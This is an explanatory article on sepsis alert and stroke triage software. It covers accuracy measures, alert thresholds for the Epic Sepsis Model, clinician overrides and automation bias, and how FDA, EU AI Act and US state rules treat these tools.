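# Sepsis alerts and stroke triage software: designing for physician override and documentation

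## How sepsis alerts and stroke triage software work

A sepsis alert is a warning, computed from the electronic health record, that a patient has or may soon develop sepsis, a life-threatening complication of infection. Stroke triage software analyses brain scans and flags those with a suspected large vessel occlusion (LVO), a blockage of one of the brain's large arteries, so that a physician reads them sooner. Hospitals use both because early treatment improves outcomes and the staff who could start it are usually busy with other patients. A clinician still makes the diagnosis and decides on treatment, and that decision may contradict the software's output. The two conditions differ greatly in how easily the clinician can check that output before deciding.

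### Sepsis and the timing of antibiotics

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection injures its own tissues and organs. *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016) defines it as life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated host response to infection. No test measures this response directly, so the paper's working criterion is infection plus a rise of two or more points in the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score. SOFA grades the lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys from 0 to 4 each. For example, a platelet count between 50,000 and 100,000 per microlitre scores two points, as does a creatinine level (a measure of kidney function) of 2.0 to 3.4 mg/dL. If a patient has no known earlier organ dysfunction, the baseline score counts as zero.

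Hospital patients with suspected infection and a SOFA score of two or more have about a 10% risk of death. In septic shock, where blood pressure needs drug support and blood lactate stays high despite adequate fluids, more than 40% of patients die in hospital. Intensive care specialists have since revised the score to create SOFA-2, which has updated cut-offs and accounts for newer organ-support drugs and devices, as *Validation of SOFA-2 score in sepsis and exploration of its extension* describes. Estimates of sepsis deaths worldwide vary widely. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites 11 million for 2017 and 21.4 million for 2021.

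The main purpose of an early sepsis warning is to reduce delays in giving antibiotics. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), which issues international treatment guidelines, recommends giving antimicrobials ideally within one hour of recognition for septic shock and for probable or definite sepsis without shock. When sepsis is only possible and the patient is not in shock, it suggests a rapid investigation and, if the concern persists, antimicrobials within three hours of the first suspicion. Its panel rated the evidence for all of these time limits as very low certainty.

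Observational studies consistently show that long delays do harm, but the evidence on the first few hours is much less clear. In *Adverse effects of delayed antimicrobial treatment and surgical source control*, an analysis of 4,792 patients in German intensive care units, 28-day mortality rose by 0.42% with each hour of delay. When the researchers grouped patients by time to treatment, they found no significant difference in mortality between treatment within one hour and treatment at one to three or three to six hours, but mortality was significantly higher after delays of more than six hours. Among the 15,317 emergency patients in *Optimal timing of antibiotics administration for sepsis or septic shock*, 35.9% of those given antibiotics within an hour died in hospital, compared with 47.4% of those treated later. Much of that gap reflected other differences between the groups. After adjustment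 for severity of illness and other factors, early treatment was associated with only about a 6% lower hazard of death. *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock* suggest against a one-hour target, partly because a deadline may lead doctors to give broad-spectrum antibiotics to patients who do not need them.

On this evidence, a sepsis alert is most useful when staff would otherwise miss the sepsis for many hours, and adds little when a doctor is about to treat the patient anyway.

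### From the health record to the bedside

Sepsis alert software calculates a score from entries in a patient's record, such as temperature, pulse, blood pressure, breathing rate and blood count. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested one widely used product, the Epic Sepsis Model, at four US health systems. The model gives each patient in the emergency department or on the wards a score between 0 and 100 and recalculates it every 15 minutes.

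At 14:00 the woman's score passes the alert threshold, and the software sends a message to her nurse, her physician or both. The hospital may withhold further alerts about her for a set time, called the silencing period, which Wong and colleagues set at eight hours in their simulation. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign suggests that after a positive screen, several staff members should gather at the bedside for a "sepsis huddle". The physician examines her, suspects pneumonia, and at 15:00 orders blood cultures, a lactate measurement and antibiotics. She first meets the Sepsis-3 criteria at 18:00, when a new creatinine result raises her SOFA score by two points.

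The developer of the Epic sepsis model advises against relying on version 2 scores from the first hour of evaluation unless a complete blood count is available. At the University of Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria within that hour and had no blood count, so the model had no usable score before onset.

Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, released version 1 of the model in 2018 and version 2 in 2022. Version 1 is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted patient data to estimate the risk of sepsis. Version 2 combines many decision trees, and a hospital can retune it using data from its own past patients. It is more accurate than version 1, but most of the patients it flagged in the four-system study did not have sepsis. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still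 used version 1.

Three other systems come from university hospitals. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) is a machine-learning system from Johns Hopkins University, where researchers studied how it affected the timing of treatment. COMPOSER is a deep-learning model from the University of California San Diego whose developers have studied survival after its introduction. Duke University's Sepsis Watch also uses deep learning, and researchers have since tested it at other hospitals.

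### From the brain scan to clot removal

An ischaemic stroke occurs when a blocked artery cuts off blood to part of the brain. According to *Automated Emergent Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Using Viz.ai Software*, large vessel occlusions (LVOs) make up roughly 30–40% of ischaemic strokes but account for 60% of dependency and death at 90 days. Many of these patients can have a thrombectomy, in which a specialist passes a catheter through the blood vessels, usually from the groin, and pulls the clot out. *Revolution in acute ischaemic stroke care* describes the pooled analysis of five early trials, with 1,287 patients, that established the treatment. In that analysis, 46.0% of patients who had a thrombectomy were living independently at 90 days, compared with 26.5% of those who had the best drug treatment alone. The *2026 Guideline for the Early Management of Patients With Acute Ischemic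 Stroke* (Prabhakaran, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) now treats thrombectomy as standard care for LVO.

The evidence on treatment timing is more consistent for stroke than for sepsis. *Success with incrementally faster times to endovascular therapy (SWIFT-EVT)* (Legere, Mohamed and colleagues, 2024) pooled five studies of patients who had a thrombectomy within six hours of symptom onset. Each hour saved before the procedure was associated with 22–25% higher odds of independence at 90 days, or about one more independent patient for every 20 treated an hour sooner.

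Suppose a 66-year-old man loses his speech and the strength in his right arm, and an ambulance takes him to a hospital that does not perform thrombectomies. Staff suspect a stroke and order a CT scan and a CT angiogram, in which injected dye makes the arteries visible. The images go to the radiologist's usual reading queue and to the triage software, which looks for a blocked artery. If the software finds a suspected large vessel occlusion (LVO), it sends an alert to the stroke team's phones within minutes. *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke* describes one such product, Viz LVO, as a notification tool that runs in parallel with normal reading. Team members can preview the images and message one another in the app, but the previews are compressed and unsuitable for diagnosis. A physician still has to read the full scan, confirm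 the occlusion, and decide whether the man should have a thrombectomy. If so, he needs a transfer. Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend that hospitals and ambulance services agree on protocols in advance to shorten the wait.

Stroke triage software saves time mainly by notifying the thrombectomy specialist earlier. Traditionally, the radiologist reads the scan, issues a report and then telephones the next person. With the software, the specialist can start preparing before the report exists, as the review *Transforming Stroke Diagnosis with Artificial Intelligence* explains. The review puts the typical saving with Viz LVO at 11 to 25 minutes. The lower figure matches the result of an earlier cluster randomised trial of 243 patients, *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*. If the benefit scales evenly with time, the estimate from Legere and colleagues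 implies that saving 11 minutes would mean roughly one more independent patient for every 110 treated. This modest gain depends on a team that is ready to act on the notification.

Several companies sell software of this kind. Viz.ai makes Viz LVO. RapidAI's software also analyses CT perfusion scans, which show blood flow through the tissue, and estimates how much of the brain is already lost and how much can still be saved. Brainomix e-Stroke includes a tool that grades early stroke damage on a plain CT scan; *Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Digital Technologies Across the Stroke Continuum* describes both. Aidoc's software flags suspected LVOs along with other urgent findings.

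### What the clinician can check

A physician who receives a stroke notification can open the angiogram and look at the artery. The software analyses each scan once to answer a narrow question, which a trained reader can usually settle in minutes.

Nothing comparable exists for sepsis. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign calls it a clinical diagnosis, which no single biomarker or test should rule in or out. At 14:00 the woman's physician has a score and a confused patient with a cough, who can't safely wait for blood cultures to grow. The score also changes as the software recalculates it. In the study by Wong and colleagues, the median number of scores per patient ranged from 11 to 93 across the four health systems. A doctor may reasonably dismiss a patient's alert at noon, and the same patient may cross the threshold again in the evening, perhaps this time with sepsis.

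Even in retrospect, it can be uncertain whether a patient had sepsis. To count sepsis cases from records, Wong and colleagues took a body fluid culture and at least two doses of antibiotics as the sign of a suspected infection, then looked for a rise in SOFA score around that time. This method counts patients only if a clinician already suspected infection and treated it, so it leaves out patients whose sepsis both the software and the staff missed. An alert may also prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that later make the alert look correct, a bias that Wong and colleagues acknowledge in their results.

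### Measures of accuracy

The usual measures all come from one table. This example uses invented numbers for 1,000 hospital patients, 40 of whom develop sepsis, with at most one alert per patient.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 24 | 96 | 120 |
| No alert | 16 | 864 | 880 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the software flags, which in this table is 24 of 40, or 60%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, here 864 of 960, or 90%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 24 of 120, or 20%. The number needed to evaluate is how many alerts staff must check to find one true case, here 120 divided by 24, or five.

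Even with a specificity of 90%, four alerts in five are false because sepsis is uncommon in this group. The software wrongly flags 10% of the 960 patients without sepsis, which is more people than the 60% it correctly flags among the 40 with sepsis. If 200 of the 1,000 patients had sepsis and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the software would flag 120 patients correctly and 80 wrongly, and PPV would rise to 60%. This is one reason a vendor's PPV from one hospital may not hold at another.

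The number needed to evaluate also depends on the unit of counting. The table counts patients, but researchers may instead count every score above the threshold and check whether sepsis followed within, say, four hours. This makes the number several times higher for the same software, so a buyer can compare two products on this measure only if both figures use the same unit.

Lead time is the time between an alert and either the onset of the condition or its recognition by a clinician. The woman with pneumonia had an alert at 14:00, antibiotic orders at 15:00 and Sepsis-3 criteria at 18:00, so the lead time was four hours to onset but one hour to recognition. The lead time to recognition is closer to what the alert could have contributed. At Oregon Health & Science University, Wong and colleagues found a median lead time of 10.3 hours to onset but 3.4 hours to recognition.

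### Overrides, alert fatigue and over-reliance

An override is a clinician's decision to act differently from what the software indicates. The most familiar form is dismissal, in which the clinician records that an alert is wrong or needs no action. A physician might dismiss a sepsis alert because bleeding is causing the patient's fast pulse and low blood pressure, or a stroke notification because the full scan shows that the artery is open.

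Clinicians also override the software when they act without an alert. A nurse may call a doctor to a patient who looks ill despite a low score, and a radiologist may find an LVO on an unflagged scan and call the stroke team. A hospital that counts only dismissed alerts as overrides will miss these cases.

In other cases, the clinician accepts the alert but departs from the accompanying treatment. For sepsis with poor blood flow to the organs, the Surviving Sepsis Campaign suggests at least 30 mL of intravenous fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, and a hospital may include that volume in the orders that open with its alert. A physician may agree that a patient has sepsis but give less fluid because the patient has heart failure. An LVO notification does not include treatment advice, so in stroke care this happens mainly with perfusion software, when a physician discounts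 its estimate of salvageable tissue in deciding whom to treat.

Overrides become less reliable when clinicians develop alert fatigue, which means they pay less attention to alerts because there are too many or because they are often wrong. In the hypothetical hospital above, an average of one in five alerts identifies a patient with sepsis. After some weeks, staff may dismiss the true alerts as quickly as the false ones.

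Over-reliance, or automation bias, is the opposite failure. The clinician follows wrong advice from the software (an error of commission) or fails to act because it gave no prompt (an error of omission). For example, a doctor might give antibiotics for a false sepsis alert without looking for another cause, or a stroke team might assume the arteries are clear because no notification arrived. A physician still needs to read an unflagged scan because the software cannot rule out an LVO, as the FDA, the US medical device regulator, reminded health care providers in its letter *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022).

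## Establishing which rules the software falls under

Before a hospital buys or builds one of these systems, it needs to know whether the law treats the software as a medical device. In the United States, the maker of such a device normally needs FDA authorisation before selling it, and must then meet the agency's conditions on testing, labelling and monitoring. Those duties don't apply to software outside the legal definition of a device. Stroke triage software is plainly a device and has its own FDA class. Sepsis alerts also fit the FDA's description of a device, yet many hospitals use one that the agency has never authorised.

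### The four criteria for exempt software

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some clinical decision support software out of the definition of a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on that exemption, lists four criteria, and software must meet all of them:

1. **Images and signals.** The software does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an ECG.
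2. **Medical information.** Its purpose is to display, analyse or print information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. **Recommendations.** Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. **Independent review.** It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

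The FDA issued the current guidance on 29 January 2026, replacing a version published on 6 January. The guidance gives the FDA's nonbinding interpretation of criteria that Congress made binding by statute. A developer may take another approach that satisfies the statute, but still has to consider which products the FDA says it will take action against.

### Applying the criteria to a sepsis alert

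A sepsis alert that works from ordinary health record entries can meet the criterion on images and signals. The FDA counts a single laboratory result as medical information, and says that routine vital signs taken at separate clinical encounters do not generally form a "pattern". Repeated measurements can form one, and software that analyses a pattern is a device regardless of its other functions. One of the agency's examples of such software reads hourly pulse oximetry and heart rate from the record and alerts staff when a patient is deteriorating.

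An alert for the woman with pneumonia might therefore meet this criterion if nurses take her vital signs a few times a day, but fail it if the software reads her bedside monitor. The guidance gives no number of readings at which the status changes. Lawyers at Polsinelli point out in the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) that the January revision does little to clarify this threshold. A developer who adds a monitor feed to an existing product should recheck its legal status.

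The criterion on recommendations is harder to meet. The alert can go to a nurse, because the FDA's definition of a health care professional includes registered nurses. However, the software may offer options or a prioritised list but not a specific diagnostic output or directive, and a message that a patient probably has sepsis is a specific diagnostic output. Since January 2026 the FDA has said it will not enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, provided only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other criterion. In the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public briefing on 11 March, an official confirmed that a single risk score can qualify on the same terms.

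Sepsis alerts do not qualify for the exemption from device regulation because they fail its criterion on independent review. The FDA says software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" does not meet this criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of the recommendation. The agency adds that automation bias increases when a situation calls for urgent action. Its list of devices includes software that analyses patient information to detect a life-threatening condition, "such as stroke or sepsis", and generates an alarm or alert.

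The March briefing left developers some room to argue that their software is not a device. FDA officials said that software does not automatically become a device by issuing alerts, being used in acute care, or predicting harm within 24 hours. A developer might make this argument for a list of patients at raised risk that a ward team reviews each morning. The argument is much weaker for a message about a patient who may need antibiotics within the hour. The agency has not defined "time-critical", an omission that the law firm Covington also noted in the 2022 version of the guidance.

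### Applying the criteria to stroke software

Software that looks for a blocked artery on a CT angiogram analyses a medical image, which is enough to fail the FDA's criteria for software that is not regulated as a device. Having the software read the radiologist's report instead of the scan would not avoid this, according to two of the FDA's examples.

Two of the algorithms that the FDA treats as devices do not analyze images. One takes the radiologist's reported findings and information collected on admission, and indicates whether to transfer the patient to a major stroke centre. The other takes a radiologist's score from a head CT and indicates whether to start a particular drug. The FDA treats both as devices because they give a specific output for a time-critical decision. For the man who has lost his speech, the software that flags his scan is a device, and so is any software that then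 advises on his transfer.

### What changed from the 2022 guidance

The FDA's previous guidance, issued in September 2022, excluded time-critical software from the exemption under the criterion on recommendations. Critics objected that the statute sets no such limit in that criterion. They also disliked that the agency required exempt software to offer several options even when only one made clinical sense. The 2026 version introduced the concession for single recommendations and moved the discussion of time-critical software to the criterion on independent review.

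Some lawyers reasonably read the revision as a loosening. Martin Makary, the FDA commissioner, presented it as cutting unnecessary regulation and said the agency would not impede tools that doctors find useful. Polsinelli lawyers wrote in the National Law Review that the update generally softens the FDA's approach. The law firm Cooley's client alert, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, calls the new position on single recommendations a significant departure but the revision as a whole incremental.

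The move changed very little for sepsis alerts. The concession applies only to software that fails the criterion on recommendations. A time-critical alert now fails the criterion on independent review, which has no concession. The Polsinelli lawyers had noticed that the 6 January text still referred to time-critical decisions under the old heading, and suggested this was an oversight. The FDA deleted the reference on 29 January but kept the sepsis and stroke alarm in its list of devices. Covington concludes that the agency's overall approach to time-critical software "remains the same".

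The examples that accompany the new concession support the same conclusion. The FDA would not enforce device rules against software that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would if the same software predicted an event in the next 24 hours. It makes a similar distinction between software that estimates mortality a year after a lung transplant and software that uses near real-time measurements to predict death in hospital and guide immediate escalation of care.

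Cooley's lawyers dispute the FDA's reasoning. They argue that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their careers, and that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 paper from an aeronautics conference. That is weak support for a rule that governs hospital software. But the FDA's position also rests on the concern that clinicians may not have time to check a recommendation, and developers still have to plan their products around the agency's current examples.

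### Why displaying the reasoning is not enough

Developers often try to make an alert reviewable by showing the factors behind it, which the FDA encourages. The agency recommends that software state its purpose and intended patients, identify its inputs, describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm, and warn the user of missing or unexpected data. It also recommends putting the information most relevant to the decision first, to avoid overloading the user. These measures do not make an alert reviewable if the physician lacks time to use the information.

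Suppose the alert at 14:00 lists the woman's temperature, pulse and white cell count. Her physician can confirm in seconds that all three are correct, but that doesn't show whether the software was right to infer sepsis, since the same values would appear in a patient with uncomplicated pneumonia. Listing them may even make a false alert more persuasive.

Developers therefore need to test whether clinicians can judge an alert independently. The FDA notes that this may require usability testing, but its officials said in March that they had no specific recommendation on how to do it. One reasonable design would give clinicians a mix of true and false alerts under realistic time pressure, with and without the explanation. If the explanation helps, clinicians should reject more of the false alerts while still acting on the true ones. If they accept more alerts of both kinds, the explanation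 is adding to over-reliance.

### Which sepsis tools have FDA authorisation

The FDA (2024) created a device class for sepsis prediction software on 2 April 2024, when it authorised Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore. The software uses up to 22 inputs to place a patient in one of four risk categories. It makes a single prediction, and only for a patient whose clinician already suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture.

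The order lists over-reliance as a risk of this kind of software and sets conditions for every later product in the class. The developer must show that the intended users can operate the software safely and interpret its results correctly in the setting where they will use it. The screen must present each output with the information needed to interpret it. The labelling must describe situations where the software may perform poorly and state that its output should not be the sole basis for deciding whether a patient has sepsis. After launch, the manufacturer must monitor real-world performance and have procedures for telling users about it.

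On 30 April 2026 the FDA (2026) cleared a second product, the Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device. It uses 115 items from the health record to monitor every adult in acute care, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. When the risk is high, it displays a flag with a summary of the clinical factors that may have contributed. Even with this summary, the FDA reviewed the product as a device and required the warning against using the flag alone.

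The clearance summary also gives buyers a rare public account of how such a product performs. Physicians reviewed the records of possible sepsis cases among 7,732 hospital encounters at four hospitals and found sepsis in 233. The software flagged 185 of these within 24 hours of onset, a sensitivity of 79.4%, and its specificity was 89.5%. The company had aimed for the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to exceed 80% on both measures, but for sensitivity it was 74.2%. The FDA still cleared the product, citing the totality of its performance. Flags shortly after onset counted as correct, so the sensitivity figure does not measure how often the software gave an early warning.

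Of the 1,895 individual flags, 221 were correct, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 11.7%, so staff would have to evaluate between eight and nine flags to find a correct one. When each encounter is counted once, the PPV is about 19%. The company's announcement in Health IT Outcomes, *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*, instead cites a 2022 study in which physicians confirmed one case in three. A hospital comparing products should ask for the FDA summary as well as the marketing material.

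These two were the only products in the class in June 2026, according to Innolitics' *SAK · Software Device To Aid In The Prediction Or Diagnosis Of Sepsis*, a copy of the FDA's database. Blood tests for sepsis risk fall under separate rules. The FDA cleared one of them, Cytovale's IntelliSep, in November 2025, but that clearance does not apply to alert software.

The Epic Sepsis Model is not in the class, although Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that more than half of US hospitals use it. Many sepsis tools have operated without FDA review as general decision support, according to MedCity News (2026). MedTech Dive reports that Prenosis sought authorisation before the agency set out a requirement to do so.

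A product isn't exempt just because it falls outside the class. An alert that computes a patient's sepsis risk from the record and notifies a clinician closely matches an example of a device in the FDA's guidance. But the example names no product and the guidance isn't binding, so the status of models built into health records remains unresolved in practice. A hospital using one should ask the vendor to state in writing whether it considers the model a device and, if not, how the model meets the criterion on independent review. The hospital should also settle who validates the model after the hospital retunes it on its own patients, as version 2 of Epic's model allows.

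Models that university hospitals build for themselves, such as COMPOSER and Sepsis Watch, raise a further difficulty because the developer and the user are the same institution. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to create a separate framework for them. He thinks they should be regulated, but not as commercial devices, and three experts interviewed for RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* agreed. Meanwhile, the conditions in the FDA's 2024 order are a sensible minimum for any hospital to apply to its own model.

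### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

European law requires the software to be designed so that clinicians can override it. Under the EU's medical device rules, software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally needs assessment by an independent body. The AI Act of 2024 classifies AI in such products as high-risk.

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to stop the system. An alert that a physician cannot close without ordering the sepsis treatment bundle would be hard to reconcile with these requirements.

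Article 26 covers deployers, which here means hospitals. They must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority matters most on a night shift, and a junior nurse who can technically dismiss an alert but expects a reprimand for doing so lacks it.

Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties were to apply to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027, and to a separate list of uses, including emergency patient triage, from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the first date to no later than 2 August 2028 and the second to no later than 2 December 2027. In December 2025 it also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk duties do not apply directly. Hospitals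 and vendors should confirm the dates in force before they write them into a contract. A control that lets clinicians disregard an alert is worth building whichever date applies.

### US rules on transparency and discrimination

Two other federal rules can apply to a sepsis model whether or not it is a medical device. The first covers health record systems certified under the government's health IT programme. Since January 2025, a developer that supplies a predictive model as part of a certified system has had to give users access to a standard set of facts about it, including its intended use, training data, validation performance, and uses the developer warns against. For a model built into the record system, this may be the most detailed account a hospital can get without negotiating for one.

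In December 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services proposed removing these requirements, often called the "model card" rule. A hospital should check whether the repeal has taken effect. Either way, it can protect itself by requiring the same disclosures in its contract.

The anti-discrimination rule, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, applies to the hospital itself. Providers that receive federal funds may not discriminate through their use of patient care decision support tools. Since May 2025 they have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from their use. Sepsis models commonly use age, so most will need this review. The hospital needs a list of inputs from the vendor and its own figures on missed cases and false alerts by patient group.

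### State laws on clinicians' authority

State laws give clinicians less direct protection than their publicity may suggest. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, requires that a licensed clinician, not an algorithm, make any health plan's decision to deny care as medically unnecessary. It applies to health plans and insurers, not to a hospital's alerts. Texas's SB 1188, in force since September 2025, allows practitioners to use AI in diagnosis if they act within their licence and review the records it creates. It also requires them to tell patients that they use AI. The Texas law makes practitioners responsible for checking the software, but it does not expressly protect a nurse or physician who overrides it against their employer's wishes.

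State legislation on medical AI is changing quickly, so a hospital should check its own state's law. It should also specify in its policy which staff may dismiss an alert, that they may do so on clinical judgement, and that a good-faith override is not grounds for discipline. Malpractice law separately governs how courts treat an override that turns out badly.

| Tool | Rule | Design duty |
|---|---|---|
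| Sepsis alert in the FDA's device class | FDA order of 2024 | Test it with its intended users, show how to interpret each output, and monitor performance after launch |
| Sepsis alert without FDA authorisation | FDA guidance of January 2026 | Obtain the vendor's written position on device status, and test whether clinicians can reject false alerts in the time they have |
| Software that flags suspected LVOs on scans | FDA device rules | Keep a physician's reading of the full scan in the workflow |
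| Algorithm that advises on stroke transfer | FDA guidance of January 2026 | Plan for device review, even if the software reads only reports |
| High-risk AI in an EU hospital | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Let users disregard or reverse the output, and give trained staff the authority to do so |
| Predictive model supplied with a certified US health record | Federal transparency rule, if still in force | Make the model's intended use, training data and validation results available to users |
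| Any decision support tool at a federally funded US provider | Section 1557 | Identify inputs such as age, sex and race, and compare errors across patient groups |

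## Setting the alert threshold

Each health system that uses the Epic Sepsis Model chooses the score that triggers an alert. A lower threshold catches more patients with sepsis but also sends staff to more patients without it. A score of 20 can carry a very different risk at one hospital than at another, so a hospital can't rely on a published threshold and has to measure this trade-off in its own patients.

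### The cost of catching one more patient

Mass General Brigham, a nine-hospital system in the north-eastern United States, measured the trade-off before deciding whether to use version 2 of the model. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes a silent run of more than five months, in which the software scored adult patients every 15 minutes but clinicians did not see the scores. The run covered 198,494 encounters (visits or stays), and sepsis developed in 2.9% of them.

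At a threshold of 9, the model flagged 82.4% of the patients with sepsis, with a positive predictive value (PPV) of 11.4%. At a higher threshold, it flagged 60% of them, with a PPV of 20%. Per 1,000 encounters, those percentages work out roughly as follows.

| | Threshold of 9 | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis flagged | 24 | 17 |
| Patients with sepsis missed | 5 | 12 |
| False flags | 187 | 70 |

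The lower threshold identifies seven more patients with sepsis and adds 117 false flags, or about 17 for each extra patient. If a nurse can rule out sepsis in five minutes, checking those 17 flags takes about an hour and a half, which many hospitals would accept. If every flag sets off blood tests and antibiotics, the burden is much greater and falls partly on patients.

Raising the threshold further has limited benefit. Dutta and colleagues found no threshold at which more than half the flags were correct, even at scores that very few patients reached.

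Epic advises matching the threshold to the people who will respond. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports the company's 2021 view that a low threshold suits a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, while attending physicians and nurses need a higher one.

### Accuracy at four health systems

Researchers usually summarise a model's accuracy as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. Because the AUROC covers every possible threshold, a hospital can use it to help compare models but not to choose a threshold.

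In the largest test of version 2, Wong and colleagues analysed 227,091 encounters at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare and MetroHealth. AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. To compare the four sites, they found the threshold at each one that caught 60% of the patients with sepsis, but a hospital may reasonably aim for a higher or lower percentage.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
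|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Sepsis among scored encounters | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts to evaluate per case within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

MetroHealth had the best AUROC, but its flags were less likely to be correct than Oregon's because sepsis was more than three times as common among Oregon's patients.

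In Michigan, 41 of every 1,000 scored encounters involved sepsis. The model flagged about 25 of these patients and missed 16. It also flagged 17% of the 959 patients without sepsis, or about 163 people. Staff would therefore have had to check about 188 patients, 13% of whom had sepsis.

Those figures leave out patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour without a blood count, and so had no usable score. These patients made up 30.1% of Michigan's sepsis encounters, or about 18 for every 41 patients with sepsis in the analysis. Including them brings the total to about 59, of whom the model flagged 25, so its sensitivity for all sepsis at the hospital was about 42%.

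For MetroHealth, the same calculation starts with 18 sepsis cases per 1,000 scored encounters. The model caught about 11, missed seven and raised roughly 40 false flags. It flagged 60% of the scored sepsis encounters but 48% of all the hospital's sepsis encounters, because 20% had no usable score.

Many of the patients without a score were probably ill enough on arrival for staff to recognise sepsis unaided, so the gap may do less harm than its size suggests. It still matters to a hospital that expects the software to screen every emergency department patient. The excluded share was only 9.8% at Emory, and Wong and colleagues point out that hospitals differ in how quickly they draw and process blood. A hospital with a large gap may gain more from faster blood counts than from a lower threshold.

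### Why a threshold does not transfer

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic suggested a threshold of 25 for a hospital's initial evaluation of version 2 of its sepsis model. At Tufts Medicine, a three-hospital system in the Boston area, that threshold caught 62% of sepsis cases. At Michigan, catching 60% required a threshold of 14, so 25 would have missed more cases. At Emory, 25 would have caught more than 60%, but with extra false alerts.

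Wong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the differences. The model seems to perform better on sepsis that begins before patients arrive than on sepsis that develops in hospital. At Emory, 72% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan. Michigan and Oregon are also referral centres, where many patients have abnormal vital signs and blood results for reasons other than sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

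A hospital-wide AUROC can also hide weak performance among the patients for whom the alert matters most. About two-thirds of the Mass General Brigham encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and sepsis was very rare among them. The model distinguished these patients from sicker ones fairly easily, which helped raise its overall AUROC to 0.89. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, one in ten of whom had sepsis, the AUROC was 0.75.

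A single threshold also works quite differently for old and young patients. At Tufts, the threshold of 25 wrongly flagged nearly a third of the patients over 69 who did not have sepsis. Among patients under 34, it wrongly flagged fewer than 1% but missed about two-thirds of the sepsis cases, though this group had only 54 cases. A hospital should know about this difference before it reviews the tool for discrimination.

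### Version 1 and Epic's reply on localisation

Much of the model's poor reputation comes from version 1. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on nearly 40,000 hospitalisations and found an AUROC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At a threshold of 6, it flagged 18% of all patients but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis. The university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how Epic labelled its data. Epic used billing records to identify sepsis and treated the time a clinician intervened as the onset, so it built a model to predict sepsis that clinicians were already recognising.

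Epic disputed the result, saying that the researchers had picked a low threshold without the tuning a hospital would do first, and that the model would probably have found 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. That is a fair point about benefit, but the model flagged nearly 7,000 hospitalisations, or about 38 for each of those 183 patients.

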